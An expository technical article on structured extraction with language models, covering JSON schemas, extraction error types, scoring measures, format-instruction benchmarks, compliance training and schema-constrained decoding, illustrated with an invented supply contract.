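# Structured extraction with language models: what format instructions and output constraints do for accuracy

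## What extraction asks of a language model, and how it goes wrong

Structured extraction means finding information in a text and returning it in a fixed form that other software can use. Typical sources are invoices, medical records, contracts and annual reports. Until recently, human annotators or models trained for one narrow task did this work. Many developers now use a large language model, a system that generates text piece by piece, and specify what to find in a written request called a prompt.

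The text from which the model extracts is the source. Two sentences from an invented supply contract make a small test case:

> Baker - Lowe Ltd. shall deliver 1,200 units by 3 November 2026. Baker - Lowe Ltd. may subcontract.

Suppose a purchasing department wants four fields from a contract. The supplier's name must be copied exactly, including any odd spacing, because someone will later search the contract for it. The quantity must be a number that a program can add up. The delivery date must be in year-month-day format, such as 2026-11-03. The last field is the penalty for late delivery, which should be explicitly marked as blank because the contract has no such penalty.

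### JSON and schemas

The usual form for such answers is JSON, a plain-text notation for data. As Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, defines it, a JSON object is a pair of curly brackets around name/value pairs. A value may be a string in quotation marks, a number, true, false, null, a list or a further object. The correct answer for the contract is:

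```json
{"supplier": "Baker - Lowe Ltd.",
 "quantity": 1200,
 "delivery_date": "2026-11-03",
 "late_penalty": null}
```

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must have and the type of each. Some contracts have no delivery date or penalty, so this schema allows null for both:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "supplier":      {"type": "string"},
   "quantity":      {"type": "integer"},
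   "delivery_date": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
   "late_penalty":  {"type": ["string", "null"]}},
 "required": ["supplier", "quantity",
              "delivery_date", "late_penalty"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

By default, as the JSON Schema reference page *object* explains, every field is optional and extra fields are allowed, so even an empty object passes. The "required" list in the last few lines of the schema prevents this. A required field can still be null if the schema allows it, so an output with "late_penalty": null is valid here, but one that omits the field is not.

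### Why a generative model cannot point

A language model handles text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, often words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the output and repeats. In *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) write this step as y_t ~ P(y_t | y_<t, X), where X is the input, y_<t is the output so far and y_t is the next token.

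That formula does not tie a token to a place in the source. Suppose the model has produced "Baker" in the supplier field. The next token could be a space with a hyphen, as in the contract, or a bare hyphen, as in most double-barrelled company names. If the model gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.3, and picks at random in those proportions, it will miscopy the name with a bare hyphen in about three runs out of ten. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe copying as a by-product of next-token prediction. Even a perfect copy may use different tokens from the source. Semin and colleagues give the example of "Hello.", which may enter the model as "Hello" and a full stop and leave it as "Hel", "lo" and a full stop.

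An encoder model instead reads the whole text and labels each input token. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, trained the encoder BERT with a final layer that assigned every token of an article to one of eighteen propaganda techniques or none. A run of tokens with the same label is a span, a continuous stretch of the source. On the contract, such a tagger would label characters 1 to 17 as the supplier. Because it outputs only labels, it cannot misquote the supplier's name, but it also cannot produce the date 2026-11-03. It needs labelled training texts for each new task, whereas a generative model needs only a prompt.

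*ConstructCIE* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the built-in pointer prevents misquotation but does not help a model choose what to quote. The study had taggers and generative models extract the causes of accidents from 530 reports on American construction sites, and sorted the errors. Quotations that occur nowhere in the report made up 0.0% of the taggers' errors and between 2.0% and 87.4% of the generative models' errors. The highest share came from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, when the prompts dealt with each causal factor separately; it fell to 28.8% when one request covered all the factors. The share never exceeded 3.7% for either Qwen3.5 model. The taggers still chose wrong passages: for one of them, 44.0% of the errors were real stretches of the report that the annotators had not marked at all.

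### The errors

Each output in this table departs from the correct answer in one field.

| Error | Wrong output | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable text | `"quantity": 1,200` | JSON numbers have no thousands comma |
| Schema violation | `"quantity": "1,200"` | A string stands where the schema requires an integer |
| Unfound span, reworded | `"supplier": "Baker-Lowe Ltd."` | The spaces around the hyphen are gone |
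| Unfound span, invented | `"supplier": "Barlow Shipping Ltd."` | No such name is in the contract |
| Wrong boundary | `"supplier": "Baker - Lowe Ltd. shall deliver"` | The copy is faithful but runs too far |
| Wrong value | `"delivery_date": "2026-03-11"` | Day and month have changed places |
| Omission | `"delivery_date": null` | The contract has a date |
| Fabricated value | `"late_penalty": "2% per week"` | The contract is silent on penalties |

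Errors that make the output unparseable do the most damage relative to their size. If 1,200 appears without quotation marks, a JSON parser reads the number 1, treats the comma as the end of the pair, and finds 200 where the next field's name should be. It then rejects the whole object, so all four fields are lost because of one character. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) ran six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 35 PDF documents, and 103 of the 210 attempts gave no valid output. A comma before a closing bracket, which JavaScript allows but JSON does not, caused 31 of these failures. Another 41 were empty responses, and nine were outputs that broke off midway. The remaining 22 produced no answer because the document exceeded a limit on pages or length.

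Schema violations can look harmless to a human reader. In *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026), a study of clinical notes, a model identified a medical coding system as "snomed" where the data standard requires its full web-style identifier. In *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)* (2025), a study of chemistry texts, models invented event types beyond the sixteen the task defined.

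Models can extract too much text or too little. The chemistry models often returned a whole clause when the task called for a single action word. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that had to copy a full laboratory procedure but stopped after the first sentence, where the full stop looked like the end of the procedure.

A model can omit a value because it fails to recognise a word. One clinical note read "Held home AAS due to GI bleed", and the system did not recognise AAS as aspirin, so it left the drug out of the record. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish omission from fabrication by comparing the output with the reference answer. In an omission, the reference has a value but the output lacks the field, so information is lost. In a fabrication, the reference has null but the output has a value, so false information enters the database, usually in perfectly valid form. Wrong values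 are equally well formed. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) cites an output that gives an occupation as "American country music artist", which every schema validator accepts even though the source supports only "country music artist".

Whether rewriting a value is an error depends on the request. Both "Baker-Lowe Ltd." and "2026-11-03" differ from the text of the contract, but the first is wrong and the second is right because of what the purchasing department asked for. Unwanted rewriting is fairly common in practice. Semin and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a sentence about the French town of "Saint - Gaudens", from a dataset with spaces around its punctuation, and the model returned "Saint-Gaudens". Searching the source for the returned string catches this error but would also reject the correct delivery date, so a developer has to decide which fields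 should be copied exactly.

### The measures

Validity measures whether an output parses and fits its schema, whatever its content. The output that has "Baker-Lowe Ltd." as supplier and everything else right does both, so its validity is 1.

Value accuracy is the number of fields with the correct content divided by the number of fields in the reference answer, which here is 3/4, or 0.75. Singh and colleagues and Ferguson and colleagues both count an invalid output as zero on every field, so an answer with an unquoted 1,200 scores 0 even though a person could read all four values. In Ferguson and colleagues' test, 4.6% of fields passed under this rule, compared with 72.9% among valid outputs alone. The second figure overstates the models' accuracy because the valid outputs came mostly from easier documents.

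Exact match is 1 if the output is identical to the target and 0 otherwise. The supplier field scores 0 because "Baker-Lowe Ltd." differs from the original. Nguyen and colleagues also count a "soft" match when a string-similarity score reaches 0.8, and this string scores about 0.94. Ferguson and colleagues let the schema set a matching rule for each field, and one of their rules treats "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" as equal. With such a rule for the supplier, value accuracy on the contract would rise from 0.75 to 1. The choice of rule can change a score substantially. On one category of accident cause, Qwen3.5 9B scored 94.0% when a span only had to contain the right keywords and 46.0% when it had to match exactly.

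For spans, all-or-nothing scoring is often too crude, and researchers count overlapping characters instead. In the version that Semin and colleagues use:

- precision = overlapping characters / characters in the predicted spans
- recall = overlapping characters / characters in the reference spans
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) distinguish a hard version, in which overlap counts only if the label matches, from a soft version that ignores labels. ("Soft" here does not refer to string similarity.) Suppose the reference marks the first "Baker - Lowe Ltd." (17 characters) as supplier and "3 November 2026" (15 characters) as delivery date. The model marks "Baker - Lowe Ltd. shall deliver" (31 characters) as supplier. It finds the exact date but labels it as the late penalty.

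| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 32/46 = 0.70 | 32/32 = 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Hard | 17/46 = 0.37 | 17/32 = 0.53 | 0.44 |

The gap between the rows shows how much the wrong label lowers the score. It can be large on real data. Da San Martino and colleagues' BERT tagger scored 37.90 out of 100 on position alone and 21.39 when the propaganda technique also had to be right. Their formula, the older one, averages precision and recall over spans instead of pooling the characters. On the contract, it gives a hard F1 of 0.35 instead of 0.44, so F1 figures from different papers may not be comparable.

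This scheme works poorly for extracted spans that can't be found in the document. "Baker-Lowe Ltd." does not appear in the contract, so it adds no predicted characters to the pooled formula. It lowers recall but doesn't affect precision, which is a light penalty for an invented quotation.

### The means of control

Developers can try to prevent these errors with methods that differ in how strictly they control the output. Without a format instruction, the model may well answer in a conversational sentence that no parser can use. An instruction such as "return JSON; copy the supplier's name exactly" makes the desired format more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Adding solved examples to the prompt usually helps further. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the average exact-match F1 of Qwen3.5 27B rose from 21.0% with no examples to 40.0% with five, but only to 48.0% with thirty. A schema in the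 prompt specifies every field name and type, but like a format instruction, it is only text that the model may not follow.

Schema enforcement, which vendors sell as structured outputs, is a form of constrained decoding in which the software blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break the schema. This prevents the model from giving a string for the quantity, but the content can still be wrong. A model that starts to write 1,200 may end up with a valid quantity of 1, because a comma after `"quantity": 1` legally ends the pair. The supplier field accepts any string, including a wrong one such as "Baker-Lowe Ltd." Stricter enforcement also doesn't always give better results. When Ferguson and colleagues moved the schema from the prompt to the vendors' enforced mode, valid outputs fell from 107 to 77 out of 210, mostly because every vendor rejected their schema for résumés.

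Enforced copying applies the same idea to the source. In Semin and colleagues' method, once the model has begun the supplier field with "Baker", it can only continue with text that follows "Baker" in the contract or close the quotation. This prevents both kinds of unfound span. The model can still put a boundary in the wrong place, and because the name occurs twice, the copied text alone does not show which occurrence the model marked. The method also needs the model's token scores, which vendors may withhold. Semin and colleagues could not apply it to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for that reason.

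A check after generation needs only the finished output, so it works with any model. A program parses the output, validates it against the schema, searches the contract for the supplier's name, and rejects any output that fails. The check doesn't fix errors, so someone must run the model again or correct the field by hand. It also accepts 2026-03-11 even if the contract gives a different date, because 2026-03-11 is a valid date.

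## Format instructions written in the prompt

A language model samples each new token from a probability distribution, y_t ~ P(y_t | y_<t, X). A format instruction is part of the input X, so it changes the probability of every token that follows. With "return JSON" in the prompt, the output becomes far more likely to start with an opening curly bracket than with "The", as in "The supplier is Baker - Lowe Ltd.", but the model can still produce that sentence.

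Small failure rates add up over a large job. If a model breaks an instruction 1% of the time, a purchasing department with 5,000 contracts gets about 50 outputs in the wrong form. With four such instructions and independent failures, about 96% of outputs (0.99⁴) follow all four, and nearly 200 contracts need attention.

### What a vague request leaves open

Suppose the prompt for the supply contract says only "extract the supplier and the terms". Someone in the purchasing department would know what that means because they know the database's columns, but the model has only the request, which many answers satisfy. It could write "Baker-Lowe Ltd. will supply 1,200 units by early November", list three terms including the right to subcontract, or copy out both sentences.

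Each explicit line in the prompt takes away one of these choices:

| Line in the prompt | What the model would otherwise have to guess |
|---|---|
| Return one JSON object and no other text. | Sentence, list or JSON, with or without a comment around it |
| Use the keys supplier, quantity, delivery_date and late_penalty. | Which terms count, and what to call them |
| Copy the supplier's name character for character. | Original wording or a tidied version |
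| Give the quantity as an integer. | 1200, "1,200" or "1,200 units" |
| Write the date as YYYY-MM-DD. | 2026-11-03, 3 November 2026 or "early November" |
| Use null if the contract has no late penalty. | null, "none", an empty string or a plausible figure |

These lines also give a program something to check. It can reject "3 November 2026" only if someone has asked for another date format.

### How well models follow format instructions

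An early benchmark, IFEval (2023), used programs to check simple requests, such as including a keyword or keeping to an approximate length. Later benchmarks test formats closer to the formats software uses. *FireBench* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models reasoning problems and questions about long documents under 21 format rules, plus coding problems that required JSON, XML or Markdown. Programs checked the form of the answers. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 86.9%, and Qwen3 235B Thinking lowest, at 39.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 64.0% and the two versions of GPT-5.1 about 63%.

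Comparing two rules helps explain these low scores. Models often see maths answers in the form `\boxed{}` during training, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B Instruct both followed a request for that form every time. When the request was for square brackets instead, GPT-4.1 complied in 53% of cases and the Qwen model in 73%. The second instruction was just as clear, but it went against a strong habit. For the three models that the benchmark includes in both reasoning and non-reasoning versions, the reasoning version always had the lower format score, by 26 points for Qwen3 235B.

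*ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of habit more directly. The researchers first had each model answer 910 questions without any format instruction and recorded its habits, such as whether it used a bullet list. They then made 5,000 prompts by adding three format rules at a time, some in line with the model's habits and some against them. Kimi K3 followed all three rules in 82.8% of its responses, GPT-5.6 Sol in 82.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 60.1% and Qwen3.5-9B in 51.8%. Everyday compliance is probably higher, since the researchers had discarded the easiest prompts. Two language models graded the responses and agreed on 88% of the judgments, and the researchers reviewed a sample of the disagreements.

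The researchers also tested one model, Qwen3.6-27B, on each rule alone. It followed 91.3% of the rules that matched its habits and 86.8% of those that didn't. From these separate results, they estimated that it would follow all three rules together 70.5% of the time, but it did so in only 64.4% of single responses. So long lists of instructions are harder to follow than the failure rates for the individual rules suggest. A general reminder can recover some of the lost compliance. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 52.8% to 65.2% when the prompt also told it to identify every constraint, plan a minimal structure, leave out unrequested content and check the result before answering.

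*FMBench* (2026) is a benchmark for Markdown, the light markup that chat assistants use for headings, lists and tables. Wang, Zhou and Ding asked four small open models to put documents into a specified layout without changing the content or its order. They built 1,100 documents and kept 300 for testing. Even before any extra training, the models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 out of 1 on structure.

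The structure scores are a loose measure. A language model summarises the output and the reference document, and the score is the similarity of the two summaries. A summary can easily hide a broken table, so a score of 0.97 doesn't mean that 97% of documents would display correctly. Additional training changed the structure scores by less than 0.01. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss fine-grained errors and suggest direct checks, such as whether every row of a table has the same number of columns.

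None of these three benchmarks is mainly about extraction. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) tested five models on extracting sample sizes, variables and other details from 52 scientific articles. For most queries, the prompt asked for a JSON list under the key "answers". The table gives the share of raw outputs that had no usable list under the right key.

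| Model | All articles in a field at once | One article at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 229B | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 10.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 16.9% | 65.4% |

All of the 122B Qwen model's failures in the last column occurred because it put the list under a wrong key, such as "result" or "data". A strict parser would lose all the content, but a few lines of code could recover it. Tan and colleagues repaired the outputs before scoring the content and found that format compliance had little to do with extraction quality. When the models had to pair each study population with its location, one article at a time, the Qwen model scored 63.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 58.5%.

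### Training for compliance

Model developers can also make compliance more likely through training. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 40,000 real schemas and asked models to write JSON that fits them. GPT-4o succeeded on 84.5% of the basic tasks. When field descriptions added rules in plain language, such as a phone number format, its score fell to 61.6%. It scored 37.1% when a string contained special characters that must be marked with a backslash in JSON. This matters for extraction because real documents are full of quotation marks and line breaks.

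The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct examples. But the researchers had trouble finding enough valid JSON for the complex schemas, so they used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. For each schema, the model writes K outputs and a validator scores each one by the proportion of its tokens that are correct. A second, learned scoring model contributes too. The training signal for output i is its advantage over the others:

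A_i = r_i − (sum of the other scores) / (K − 1)

Suppose four attempts score 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. The first has an advantage of 1.0 − 1.4/3, or about +0.53, so training makes similar outputs more likely. The last has an advantage of about −0.53 and becomes less likely. Partial scores are important because if the validator scored outputs only as valid or invalid, four invalid attempts would all have scores and advantages of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them.

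On the whole test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.5% before training, 60.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 79.7% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also did less damage to the model's other abilities. When answering in JSON on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the original model scored 71.8%, the fine-tuned model 67.0% and the model trained with reinforcement learning 70.7%.

Simple schemas no longer distinguish models well. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) reports that output from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a small open model, already fits the schema in 88–96% of cases on an older JSON benchmark, and in nearly all cases after reinforcement learning. But on harder schemas, the paper's training method scored up to 14 points higher than an earlier form of reinforcement learning.

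A model trained only for validity could earn full reward for well-formed but wrong extractions. *EAGER* (Adjali, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate rewards for different qualities. The task is to find events in a text, along with the words that signal each event and its participants. One reward checks whether the output parses, and another checks whether each extracted passage occurs verbatim in the source. Others penalise superfluous events, missing events and passages that run too long. *EAGER* rescales each reward separately so that one that varies widely doesn't dominate the rest. The method outperformed prompting, supervised fine-tuning and earlier reinforcement learning across seven datasets.

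The prompted models in that comparison did surprisingly badly. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 reached an average F1 of only 9.5, while GoLLIE-13B, a much older model trained specifically for extraction, reached 17.3. On one medical dataset, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 18.9. The larger model probably scored lower because its answers departed from the annotators' conventions, which a handful of examples did not convey, and not because it understood the texts so much less.

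### Names, descriptions, order and examples

A language model processes a field name like any other text, and because the name comes before the value, it influences the value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, had seven small open models solve school maths problems in JSON. In one version, the field for the working was named "steps". In another, its name was an instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all reasoning. Changing only the name in the enforced schema raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B from 60.5% to 48.5%. The Llama model did best, at 68.5%, when the long name was in both the enforced schema and the schema text in the prompt. The same numbers are unlikely for a field such as "supplier", which needs little working out, but the results are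 a reason to test field names before relying on them.

A schema can also include a description of each field, but vendors' guidance leaves it unclear what belongs there. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, points to an example in OpenAI's documentation where the description gives an instruction about when to fill the field: "Type of violation, if the content is violating guidelines. Null otherwise." To test whether the schema is a good place for instructions, Lin had ten model configurations from OpenAI and Anthropic sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories with invented names, so the models could not guess what the categories meant. Lin put the definitions either in the schema or in the system prompt, the part of the input that holds a developer's standing instructions.

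Putting the instructions in the system prompt worked clearly better for GPT-4.1 (89.6% against 77.1%) and for GPT-5.4 without reasoning (91.3% against 80.0%). The other eight configurations showed almost no difference, and several were perfect with either placement. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which compared lists, tables and prose as layouts for the instructions, also found that placement matters at least as much as layout and that the better placement depends on the model.

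Contradictory definitions do far more harm than poorly placed ones. When Lin kept the correct definitions in the system prompt but swapped the ones in the schema, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7.1% and GPT-5.5 without reasoning fell from 100% to 73.3%. Such a contradiction could easily arise if someone updates the prompt and forgets the schema.

The order of fields matters for the same reason as their names, because the earlier fields are part of the model's input when it writes each later one. Lin added a required field for free-text reasoning before the category, and accuracy rose by 15 to 24 points in the five configurations that had room to improve. That was a classification task. In extraction, fields that require a judgment, such as whether a clause counts as a penalty, are more likely to benefit than fields copied from the contract, such as a supplier's name, which need much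 less reasoning.

Nested outputs add another difficulty because each value must go in the right record. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Values, Wrong Places*, removed the reading part of the task by giving models 48 complete records in a flat list and asking for the same data as nested JSON, with rules that determined every position. In one test, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. Usually a whole record had moved, as when a student from Class 1 appears under Class 2 with the correct name and grade.

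The researchers then tried two changes. They sorted the input to match the order of the desired output, and replaced the nested output with flat entries, each under its full path (school, class, student). The table shows how many of 24 tasks each model got completely right.

| Model | Neither change | Sorted input | Flat output | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
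| Ministral 3 8B | 0 | 17 | 0 | 24 |

Larger models need this help less. In a separate test with neither change, Gemma 4 31B solved 23 of 24 tasks and Qwen3.5-27B solved 20. Developers usually can't sort the facts in a contract before the model has read it, but they can ask for flat entries and have a program build the nested structure from them.

Examples work best when they resemble the case at hand. *AAS-RAIL* (2026) describes a system that extracts product data for Asset Administration Shells, a standard form of digital description for industrial equipment. With the same fixed examples in every prompt, Qwen-3.6 35B got 50.2% of the values right. Relevant example values from other products raised this to 62.6%. Fuller guidance, which a language model had written for each property to explain what to look for, helped more than the example values and raised accuracy to 73.8%. Accuracy was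 still 70.1% when the system picked that guidance at random from properties with the same name.

Rewording a prompt without changing its content has a smaller but not negligible effect. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, had two sizes of GPT-5.4 fill in one schema from 1,500 hospital discharge summaries, using three prompts: one in continuous prose, one that asked for supporting quotations first, and one written as a questionnaire. With the larger model, switching prompts changed the recorded main reason for admission in about one in eight summaries. Switching to the smaller model with the same prompt changed it in almost half. Murin had no reference answers, so these figures measure stability, not accuracy. In a larger sample with the smaller model, the prompts disagreed most often over catch-all categories such as "other", where the schema doesn't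 settle which label is right.

### The same extraction with and without a format

The obvious way to test explicit instructions is to run the same extraction with a bare request and then with a full specification. Few researchers have done this, so the claim that precise outputs depend on explicit constraints has less direct support than its popularity suggests.

*TASER* (Cho, Fielding and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses GPT-4o to find the tables of investments in funds' annual reports and then extract the holdings. In one version, the prompt for finding the tables contained only the text of the page. In another, it also contained the full schema for the holdings. Adding the schema raised the F1 score for finding tables from 55.7 to 59.4. It also reduced the total error in the extracted amounts by 4%, from $107.1 million to $102.8 million, out of $731.7 billion, though this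 may be because the system chose better pages, not because it read them more accurately. More instruction didn't always help. A third version, with a minimal schema, a few examples and a request for reasoning, had the largest error, $120.6 million.

Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, varied the format more systematically. They had 22 open models, and GPT-4o for comparison, extract data from 995 messages such as support tickets and sick-leave requests. Their five strategies differed in whether the prompt told the model to follow a schema and an example, and in whether the software's JSON setting was on. The strategy mattered more than model size. The right strategy made weaker models reliably produce valid output, but it also increased the number of errors in the content.

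Part of that increase may come from how the results were counted, since an output that doesn't parse has no values to get wrong. The messages were also unusually easy to extract data from. GPT-4o had written them from finished JSON records, and the researchers had removed or corrected those that didn't match, so every field had an answer in the text. A real contract with no late penalty would be a harder test because that field would have no answer.

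## Decoding that enforces a schema

Unlike a format instruction, schema enforcement doesn't rely on the model to follow the format. It leaves the model unchanged and alters only the step between computing token probabilities and sampling from them.

### The mask

Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into a form that lets it check the output character by character. For a flat schema such as the one for the contract, a finite automaton is enough. It has a set of states, including one start state and some accepting states in which the output is complete, and a transition function δ(q, c) that gives the state that follows q when the next character is c. After `{"supplier": "Bak`, the automaton is in the state for "inside the supplier's name". Another letter leaves it there, and a quotation mark moves it to the next state.

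Some states are dead ends, from which no further text could produce a valid output. A state is live if at least one path leads from it to an accepting state. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) uses this to define the allowed tokens in state q:

V(q) = {w : δ*(q, w) is live}

Here w is a token and δ* applies δ to its characters one after another. So the software allows a token if the output could still end validly after it. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again:

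P_mask(y_t | y_<t, X) = P(y_t | y_<t, X) × 1[y_t is allowed] / Z_t

The bracket 1[…] is 1 for an allowed token and 0 otherwise, and Z_t is the model's total probability for the allowed tokens. The software samples a token from P_mask, moves the automaton to the new state and repeats.

Suppose that for the first token of the contract's record, the model gives "The" a probability of 0.6, `{"` 0.3 and `{` 0.1. The mask removes "The", so Z is 0.4. The probability of `{"` rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and that of `{` to 0.25. If the software draws `{"`, generation continues as follows, assuming that the fields must appear in the schema's order:

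| Output so far | Examples of allowed tokens | Examples of blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| `{"` | `supplier`, `supp`, `s` | `vendor`, `quantity` |
| `{"supplier": ` | `"`, `"B` | `Baker`, `null`, `[` |
| `{"supplier": "Baker` | Almost everything, including ` -` and `-` | A raw line break |
| `… "quantity": ` | `1`, `120` | `"`, `null`, `about` |
| `… "late_penalty": ` | `null`, `"` | `0`, `none` |

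The mask changes the token probabilities a lot at the keys but very little inside the supplier's name, where Z is close to 1. In the penalty field, it allows both the correct null and the start of an invented sentence.

Software can find the allowed tokens by testing the whole vocabulary at every step, but even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 50,257 tokens to test each time. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) describes a method that lists the allowed tokens for each state of the automaton once, before generation starts, and then only looks up the list at each step. The paper's example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, every token except "A" is allowed. After ".2", only "42" and "1" are allowed, because a second decimal point would be illegal.

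A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep track of brackets nested to arbitrary depth. Schemas that refer to themselves need a context-free grammar, whose rules can contain one another, and a parser with a stack that records which brackets are still open. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a web page whose components can contain other components. A contract with nested clauses would have the same structure.

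### Tokens that cross boundaries

Schemas and grammars describe characters, but models produce tokens, which can span several grammatical units. The supplier's name ends in a full stop, after which the JSON needs a closing quotation mark and a comma. Many vocabularies have a single token for all three characters, `.",`. An engine that accepts only one grammatical unit per token would block it and force the model to write the characters separately. The text would be the same, but the model would have to continue from a token sequence that was rare in its training data.

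Willard and Louf describe a related problem with the Python code `def foo():`. If the tokens so far spell `def f`, an ordinary parser treats `f` as the complete function name. But the next token may be `oo(`, which finishes the name and opens the bracket. The engine therefore has to allow for `f` being either the whole name or only its start, and to determine which series of grammatical units each token could complete.

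This bookkeeping used to be slow. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) report in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that earlier tools took more than a second per token or more than 30 minutes of preparation for each grammar. Their tool, written in just 800 lines of Python, prepares only the sequences of units that real tokens can produce. In their tests, other tools often crashed or gave incorrect outputs, so an engine's guarantee depends on the quality of its code. The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reduces the delay further, so generation runs almost as fast as without a mask, both for programming languages and for JSON that follows a schema.

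### Why masking differs from choosing among valid outputs

The mask can distort the results because it allows any token that some valid ending could follow, even if the model would almost never write that ending.

Suppose the model has written `"quantity": ` and is likely to copy 1,200 with its comma. It gives "1" a probability of 0.9 and "120", the beginning of 1200, a probability of 0.1. Without constraints, it would finish a valid record with probability 0.9 after "120" but only 0.01 after "1", because it would nearly always follow "1" with a comma and 200.

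The schema allows both tokens, so masking leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. In about nine runs out of ten, the model generates the comma, which ends the field at 1, and the mask then blocks 200.

Now suppose that the software lets the model write complete records without a mask and throws away the invalid ones. This is rejection sampling, and it gives a very different result:

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share of valid records |
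|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1` | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| `120` | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.91 |

Only 9% of the valid records begin with "1", compared with 90% under masking. But only about one record in ten is valid, so the software needs ten attempts on average to produce a valid one.

The mask still hasn't made the right answer less likely. The answer's probability was at most 0.09 without the mask and is about 0.10 with it. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking can't reduce the chance of a correct answer that fits the constraint. But masking misses most of the possible improvement, which would have raised the probability from 0.09 to 0.91. These probabilities are invented, and a model that has the schema in its prompt would rarely favour the comma so strongly.

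Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, described this problem formally and proposed a correction. Their target is the distribution that rejection sampling would give, in which each valid output keeps its probability relative to the other valid outputs:

Q(y) = P(y) × 1[y is valid] / (total probability of all valid outputs)

To sample from Q one token at a time, the software would have to weight each token by what may follow it:

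Q(y_t | y_<t) ∝ P(y_t | y_<t) × c(y_1 … y_t)

The factor c is the probability that the model, continuing without a mask, would produce a valid output. In the example, c is 0.01 after "1" and 0.9 after "120". Ordinary masking replaces c with 1 whenever it is above zero. Computing c exactly is impractical because it depends on every possible continuation.

The distortion can be large. In a small experiment, Park and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and about 90% of its unconstrained strings did. They then imposed a grammar that accepted only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, and the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and the grammar allowed both, but after an initial 0 the model could only write more zeros.

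Their correction, called ASAp, learns c from repeated attempts. It starts by setting c to 1 for every legal token, as masking does. After each output, it lowers its estimates based on how much probability the mask blocked at each step. In the contract example, the first run probably gives a quantity of 1. The mask blocked about 99% of the probability after the comma in that run, so ASAp lowers c for "1" to 0.01. In the second run, "1" has a probability of 0.009/(0.009 + 0.1), or about 8%. Once a run through "120" has lowered that token's c to 0.9, the probability of "1" settles at the exact value of 9%.

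The estimates improve much more slowly with long outputs. Park and colleagues ran masking and ASAp 2,000 times each on 36 tasks with Mistral-7B, mostly writing small programs that had to meet a specification. ASAp got closer to the target distribution on the programming tasks, but the two methods solved almost the same set of problems. ASAp gave a correct program 1,588 times on one task, compared with 12 for masking, but only 69 times on another, compared with 363 for masking. The researchers name slow convergence as the main limitation, and *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp must discover each invalid continuation before it can correct for it, and that the number of invalid continuations grows exponentially with length.

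Later methods use the extra computation differently. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly revises a complete valid output. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps many partial outputs and regularly replaces the unpromising ones. According to *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025), revision can converge quickly on structured tasks, while sequential Monte Carlo suits graphics processors but needs more memory.

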